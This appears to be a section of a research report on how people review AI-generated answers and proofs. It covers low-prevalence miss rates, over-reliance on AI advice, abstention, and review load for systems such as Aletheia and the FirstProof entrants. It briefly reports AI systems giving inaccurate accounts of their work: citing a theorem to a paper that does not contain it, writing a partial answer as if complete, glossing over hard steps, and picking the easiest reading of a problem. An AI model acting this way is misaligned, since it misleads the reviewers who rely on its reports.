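Radiologists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the radiologists' cases then had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They also knew that the later session was an experiment, so the frequency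 of cancer was not the only difference.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people can still distinguish them from everything else about as well, but they require more evidence before reporting one. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller than the published one.

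Some of these misses come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people corrected many of them when they had the chance. Such haste seems less likely to explain the hospital results, because the radiologists reported each case in their usual way.

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but they miss fewer in total. At the rates Evans and colleagues measured, reviewers would miss 3 errors in 1,000 answers that contained 10, and 60 in 1,000 answers that contained 500. The effect is therefore no reason to prefer a less accurate solver. But a team that estimates a good solver's error rate from the errors its auditors find will underestimate it.

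Asking reviewers to take more care may not fix the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. Only short bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms.

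Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted known targets among the ordinary cases and told people afterwards whether they had been right. People then missed fewer targets, but the benefit depended on how often the researchers had planted that kind of target. Frequency also mattered in a game where players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A team that audits proofs could plant faulty ones among them, but planted arithmetic errors might not help reviewers notice an unjustified lemma.

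These experiments all tested visual search, where people judge each picture separately and usually quickly. A proof reviewer follows one connected argument, and the failure of a later step may reveal an early error. Wrong answers to hard problems may also be too common for the effect to matter, since a reviewer expects to find a mistake when the selective risk is 86%. But a long proof can have one faulty step among hundreds of sound ones, and reviewers might still miss it because such steps are rare.

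### Accepting a fluent wrong answer

A reviewer may find the solver's error and then accept the solver's argument that it isn't one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered short questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer.

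When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a chatbot that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Conversations were also much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, which is a reason to be cautious about letting reviewers discuss a doubtful step with the solver.

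Reviewers of hard problems rarely get such feedback, because their own verdict is often the only check. Feedback can also make reviewers worse when a solver is usually right. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right made them even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find.

Reviewers sometimes need to abstain too, and seeing an answer makes them less willing to. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people questions about small visual details in films, nearly all of which the AI model answered incorrectly. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. When the model's answer appeared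 automatically, the figures were 35% without AI and 1% with it.

In the experiment that also measured confidence, access to the model cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30% to 76%. Financial incentives helped only a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without it.

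Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested people on reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that these people were 25 points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. With a cash bonus and immediate feedback, people rejected 42% of the faulty advice, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

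Professionals can also be misled in their own field, especially by an answer that comes with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, looked at an AI system's answers and cited sources, and could then revise their own answers. The system helped overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

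When the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that none of the sources supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which sources gave support, so the experiment does not prove that the sources changed their minds.

### What to hand over with an abstention

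When a solver abstains, the reviewer has no wrong answer to accept but has more work to do, usually on a harder problem than average. The solver can help by passing on its reason for abstaining, its attempts, any partial results and the step that failed. None of the experiments above tested this combination on a long problem or measured whether it saves time, so the evidence for including each item is indirect.

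The solver's reason for abstaining is quick to read and helps the reviewer decide whether the case needs a specialist or should go back to the asker. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people recognise unanswerable questions less reliably than answerable ones, so a solver that detects missing information in a question should state what is missing.

A record of failed attempts can save a specialist from repeating them, but it may also discourage the specialist from trying a method that works. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model that first abstained on a puzzle often solved it on a later try. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a method, and the record is more useful if it gives the step where each attempt failed.

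Partial results are riskier, because the reviewer may build on a mistake in them. It helps if the solver marks which steps a program has checked. When a Lean file has a gap marked "sorry", the proof checker has verified the rest, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem. That judgement can be difficult. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), pairs of human reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time on 69 translations into Lean that a model had already rejected. Reviewers may also overlook whatever a partial result leaves out, as the missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' study suggest. Listing the unresolved steps first might reduce this risk.

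When a threshold withholds a finished answer, the team must also decide whether to show it to the reviewer. Checking an answer can be much quicker than solving the problem, but a wrong answer can mislead. Bondi and colleagues measured how much correct predictions raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it when predictions were shown alone. Given those effects, showing predictions would raise average accuracy only if more than 63% of them were right. The break-even point is about 38% using Shaw and Nave's figures.

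In *Theoria*, about 72% of the answers that the verifier declined were right. That is above both break-even points, so reviewers should see those answers. If a solver is right on only one research problem in ten, reviewers should probably try the problem themselves before they look at its answer. The break-even points come from photographs and short puzzles, and a specialist with days to check a proof may be harder to mislead.

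### Accuracy as the workload grows

There is little direct evidence on how a heavier workload affects reviewers' accuracy. PsyPost reports that in one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, time limits generally lowered accuracy, and people still relied heavily on the AI. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and the tendency to miss rare targets. But those limits were seconds long, and the tasks with strict limits may have been easier in other ways.

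*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 people searching for rare or common targets. Reviewers' minds presumably wander more towards the end of a long day of checking mostly correct answers, but that is a guess. It is even more speculative to apply results from these search tasks to a referee who usually checks two long proofs a month and now receives four.

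The queueing calculations for routing used the same reviewer error rate however many cases were waiting. If reviewers make more mistakes when they are busy, deferring a case helps less as the queue grows, so the threshold should fall further than it does in those calculations.

A team could measure how workload affects its reviewers' accuracy by planting cases with known answers in their normal work and comparing busy weeks with quiet ones. Evans and colleagues propose planted cases as a routine quality check for radiologists. For short factual answers, this would add little work. For research proofs, each planted case could take days of a specialist's time, so a team could rarely plant enough of them to detect anything but a large change.

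## Review load in research mathematics

Several teams have published their AI systems' abstentions and wrong proofs in research mathematics along with the successes, so we can work out how much reviewers had to read for each useful proof. The amount matters because, for many research problems, only a few people can judge a proposed proof.

### How Aletheia reaches "No solution found"

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's mathematics agent Aletheia, which works in a loop. A generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser changes the proof in response. The loop repeats until the verifier approves a proof. If the verifier approves none within a preset number of attempts, Aletheia replies "No solution found".

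The designers found that a model can identify flaws in a finished proof that it overlooked while writing it, so the verifier can catch errors the generator missed even though all three components run on Gemini models. They suggest the model may overlook these flaws because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia answered 29 and scored 98.3% on those. On FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of its answers right. If each answer is either right or wrong, Aletheia was wrong on fewer than 11% of the exercises and abstained on more than 40%. Its guess rate was therefore below about 21%, and most of its failures on the harder set were abstentions. Feng and colleagues say these abstentions made their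 work with mathematicians more efficient, but they give no figure for the time saved.

### 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia, with a weaker base model, on 700 problems of Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. It proposed solutions to 212 and returned nothing usable on the other 488, so its coverage was 30%. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what mathematicians made of the 212 responses. They set 12 aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

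- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but did not address the problem Erdős had in mind.
- 13 were correct and addressed the intended problem.

The team therefore graded about 15 responses for each useful one. The selective risk was 68.5% if only mathematical errors count as wrong, and 93.5% if misread problems do too. Eight of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, and *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* moves a ninth into that group. That leaves four new results, or one for every 50 graded responses. The team's experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

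Mathematicians who mostly worked in other areas first graded the responses quickly and cut them to 27 candidates. A smaller group of specialists then read those carefully, only about two for each useful solution. The first pass may have rejected some good solutions, because the team accepted noisier judgements in exchange for speed.

Checking the mathematics took the team less time than finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Problem 1089, for example, is answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős. On Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem as stated on the website, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was faulty.

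A misread problem can take more review than a wrong proof. A reviewer can stop reading a wrong proof at its first fatal error, but a correct solution to the wrong problem has no such error, and the reviewer has to know what Erdős meant. Some of this work was avoidable, because many of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning, and the team had not given Aletheia the website's definitions. Providing them may not be enough, though, because Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer.

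### Were the withheld problems solvable?

Aletheia's abstentions saved the team from reviewing up to 488 more responses, but some of the problems it skipped may have been solvable. By the end of January 2026, other AI systems had solved six problems from the set that Aletheia had not solved: numbers 205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729. Feng and colleagues list the six without distinguishing those on which Aletheia abstained from those it got wrong.

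More important solutions came later. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, name three famous problems that AI has solved, numbers 90, 146 and 183. Zvi Mowshowitz adds number 180 in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If all four were among the 700, AI has since solved at least ten problems that Aletheia missed.

Other models, some much stronger, solved those ten problems, so they do not show that Aletheia abstained too often. To measure over-abstention, specialists would have to grade the proofs that Aletheia's own verifier rejected, which is the work the abstentions were meant to save. Grading only a small sample would leave the rate uncertain. If specialists graded rejected proofs for 30 of the 488 problems and found every one wrong, the true share of correct proofs could still be almost 10%, or about 46 problems.

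Many of the remaining Erdős problems are hard. Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open, based on difficulty and interest. The best of five AI systems solved 3% of the 68 on a budget of $300 per problem.

### FirstProof's first batch

Every problem in FirstProof has a human proof, so an abstention there always means the solver failed to solve a solvable problem. For the first batch, in February 2026, Google ran two versions of Aletheia with different base models. Both abstained on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 6 and answered the other six. The table follows the majority of experts on Problem 8.

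| | Correct | Faulty | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Agent B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Better proof for each problem | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The last row is the result Google reported, and it depends on human review. Feng and colleagues acknowledge using their own expertise to choose between the two agents' proofs. Someone who wanted those six correct proofs would have had to read twelve.

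The three faults differed in kind. Agent B interpreted a technical term in Problem 5 in an outdated sense, and experts found agent A's proof for Problem 8 inadequate. Agent A's proof for Problem 7 contained a mathematical error. It applied a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without the finiteness conditions the rule requires.

All three faulty proofs had passed Aletheia's verifier and then a final check by Gemini 3 Deep Think, which rejected only agent B's attempt at Problem 3. The error in Problem 7 is hard for other AI checkers too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used this error to test a checker built on GPT-5.4. The researchers first cut the proof down to the part with the original error and added a missing assumption, because the checker could easily have objected to something less important otherwise.

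Problem 8 shows that adding reviewers doesn't always settle a case. Three specialists approved agent B's proof before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions. In the end, five of seven experts accepted it. None of them found an error, but they disagreed about whether a proof with some sketchy steps counts as "publishable after minor revisions".

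The organisers had also tried publicly available models. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct. At one proof per problem, a reader who checked all ten would review five proofs for each correct one.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and at first thought six of its proofs were probably right. InfoQ reports that the company cut this to five after a flaw emerged in its proof of Problem 2. The five included proofs of Problems 4 and 6, on which both Aletheia agents had abstained, so at least half of Aletheia's abstentions were on problems another AI system could solve that month. OpenAI's staff supervised the work to some extent and chose the best of several attempts, whereas Aletheia ran without help.

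The organisers had planned to let mathematicians assess the proofs informally on a message board. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to vet and set up formal refereeing for the next batch.

### The second batch: 39 proofs and 30 referees

In June 2026 the organisers ran four systems on ten new problems and received 39 of the 40 possible solutions. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 6 was missing because of connection errors. Two or three of the 30 referees read each solution, and the editors then gave it one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

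A flawed proof needed minor rather than major revisions if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would have to check the correction.

*First Proof Second Batch* reports that 17 solutions received one of the top two grades, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Five of the 22 failures (major revisions and rejections) included a statement that the work was partial or an acknowledgement of the gap. The table counts those five, and the missing solution, as abstentions.

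| System | Passed | Failed without warning | Abstained | Guess rate | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 2 | 2 | 50% | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 6 | 3 | 67% | $1,014 |

In one of its abstentions, on Problem 4, ProofCouncil made very clear that it had not reached the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro never abstained; its prompt ruled out doing so. Momus gave the least useful warning. It called its answer to Problem 9 partial at the start, then wrote much of the rest as if the solution were complete.

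The referees met for two days, so they did at most 60 referee-days of work, or about 1.5 per submission and 3.5 per accepted proof. The proofs were at most 12 pages long, and the organisers already had a human solution to each problem. Refereeing a proof of an open problem would probably take longer.

The way the proofs failed also made them slow to check. Referees repeatedly found proofs that gave routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. For Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who wrote the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and it does not appear in that paper. Guth's field is small enough that all three referees noticed. On Problem 5, the same model cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds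 only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error.

Some failed answers were slow to review because they were nearly right. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" that is not in the literature but that the referees thought was probably true. They spent a long time trying to prove it and debated whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions. On Problem 10, one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's proof.

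More computing reduced the number of bad proofs. ProofCouncil mainly uses the model behind ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with extra rounds of checking. On the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil had two more accepted proofs and three fewer unflagged failures than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, for about $3,100 more. At 1.5 referee-days each, reviewing three failures takes specialists 4.5 days, so the extra computing could be good value.

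### The third batch: points for not answering

First Proof (2026) says in its press release that the organisers changed the scoring in October 2026 to favour no answer over a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1. An abstention scored zero, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or higher.

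ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, which runs on an open-weight model, solved none. Siege declined five problems, all of which other systems solved. Two of its five submissions did not solve the problem, so its selective risk was 40%, compared with 30% for Astra, which submitted all ten.

Siege's abstentions did not make up for its lower accuracy. If each proof is graded as simply right or wrong, Siege outscores Astra only when the penalty for a wrong proof is more than four times the credit for a right one. Referees also read 1.7 Siege submissions for each correct proof, compared with 1.4 for Astra. The two systems use different base models, so this comparison does not show what Siege would have scored without abstaining. Its five withheld proofs might all have been wrong. Humanize is a clearer case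 for abstaining, because every proof it submitted had major errors.

Thirty reviewers again met for two days. The five systems produced 23 correct proofs in total, so the review took at most 2.6 referee-days per correct proof, down from 3.5 in June. Better solvers explain at least part of the drop, although the problems and the grading scale had also changed.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of results, from an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". If each family corresponds to one problem, about 91% of the problems led to no manuscript for mathematicians to read.

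Refereeing the 722 manuscripts on the remaining problems would still take about 1,100 referee-days at the second batch's rate of 1.5 referee-days per proof. Some manuscripts came with Lean proofs. If half did, refereeing only the other half would still take about 540 referee-days, or 18 days of full-time work for 30 people. Both figures are probably too low, because these were open problems with no human solution to compare against.

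The release's presentation added to the work. *Slopocalypse*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, complains that its author scrolled through a long list of papers before realising it was only a fraction of the total.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from a cluster without Lean proofs. These withdrawals don't give an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have refereed the whole collection in so short a time. Roberts also mentions later corrections and withdrawals in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

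### What formal proof removes and what it leaves

If a proof is written in Lean, a program can check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark uses a careful version of this check. A person first approves the formal statement of the conjecture. After that, nobody has to read a proof to know that it is valid, because a program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, leaves no gaps, adds no new axioms and does not redefine any of the terms.

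People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Problem 741, for example, concerns the "density" of a set, which can mean several things. An AI agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for a second, while a third remains open. Mowshowitz similarly pointed out that the Lean proofs for ten results OpenAI released in August 2026 do not guarantee that the results are what the company says they are.

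Formal proof also cannot show whether a result is new or important, and it may not help anyone understand the result. In January 2026, an AI system solved Problem 728 with a Lean proof that people could not easily read. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a version in ordinary prose. Its author wrote it with a lot of help from ChatGPT, then checked everything by hand to the standard of a journal submission, although Lean had already confirmed the original proof.

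In the Erdős run, a reliable formal check would have removed the 137 flawed responses and left 63, so the team would have graded roughly five responses for each useful one instead of 15. They would still have had to search the literature, which was part of the longest step.

Feng and colleagues write that formal verification cannot help with misread problems either, but it can if a person writes the formal statement beforehand, because the solver then can't choose an easier reading. The team would have had to prepare 700 statements instead of interpreting 212 responses, but it could have reused the statements for every later system. FirstProof's referees have to review each new set of proofs from scratch.

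Accepting only formal proofs lowers coverage. Some problems are hard to state in Lean, and many standard results are missing from its library, so a solver may have a correct argument that it cannot formalise and must then abstain.

### When checking costs as much as proving

In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Alex Kontorovich objects that checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing it. If mathematicians have to verify every AI-written theorem before building on it, Kontorovich asks, why not work out the mathematics directly? The review-load formula supports this objection in the extreme case where checking takes as long as proving, because even a correct answer then saves no time and every wrong one wastes some.

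Real problems vary enormously in how close they come to that case. The mathematicians who wrote the second batch's problems reported how long their own proofs had taken. The last column of the table is the number of AI submissions multiplied by the average of 1.5 referee-days, so it does not show how long each problem's referees actually worked.

| Problem | Time the human authors needed | AI proofs accepted | Rough referee-days |
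|---|---|---|---|
| 6, lattice theory | 4–5 months | 2 of 3 | 5 |
| 5, stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 | 6 |
| 4, metric geometry | about 3 working days | 0 of 4 | 6 |
| 7, topology | 3–4 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 |

For Problems 5 and 6, checking took a small fraction of the time the human proof had taken. For Problem 4, the referees may have spent longer rejecting four wrong proofs than Guth had spent finding a correct proof. Even for Problem 7, where every AI proof was correct, one of the authors could probably have solved the problem faster than the referees could check the submissions. Kontorovich's objection is therefore strongest where a specialist could do the work quickly, though it may be hard to know in advance which problems those are.

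The imbalance grows as proofs get cheaper to produce. GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs in the third batch cost $36 in total, far less than a day of one referee's time would cost.

One way to reduce the review load is to let AI do most of the checking. In *QED* (2026), an AI verifier read 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects and accepted 17. Experts then had 17 proofs to read instead of 214, and they agreed with the verifier on all of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true error rate among accepted proofs could be as high as 16%. The verifier may also have rejected correct proofs among the other 197. Aletheia's verifier did far worse on the Erdős problems, where about two thirds of the gradable responses it passed were flawed. A team would therefore need to audit its own verifier before trusting it.

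Having solvers abstain more often is another way to reduce the review load. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in exchange for more reliable ones, because experts have little time for checking. They did not base this on a survey. Kontorovich goes further and would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs than 100 a day without them, even if 99 of the 100 were correct.

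That preference makes sense for theorems that other people will build on, but an unchecked proof can still be useful as a suggestion, as Kontorovich acknowledges. When Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo worked on a problem about interacting particles, Aletheia gave them a high-level plan. In some parts they kept only its statements and wrote the proofs themselves, so they did not have to check Aletheia's arguments there.
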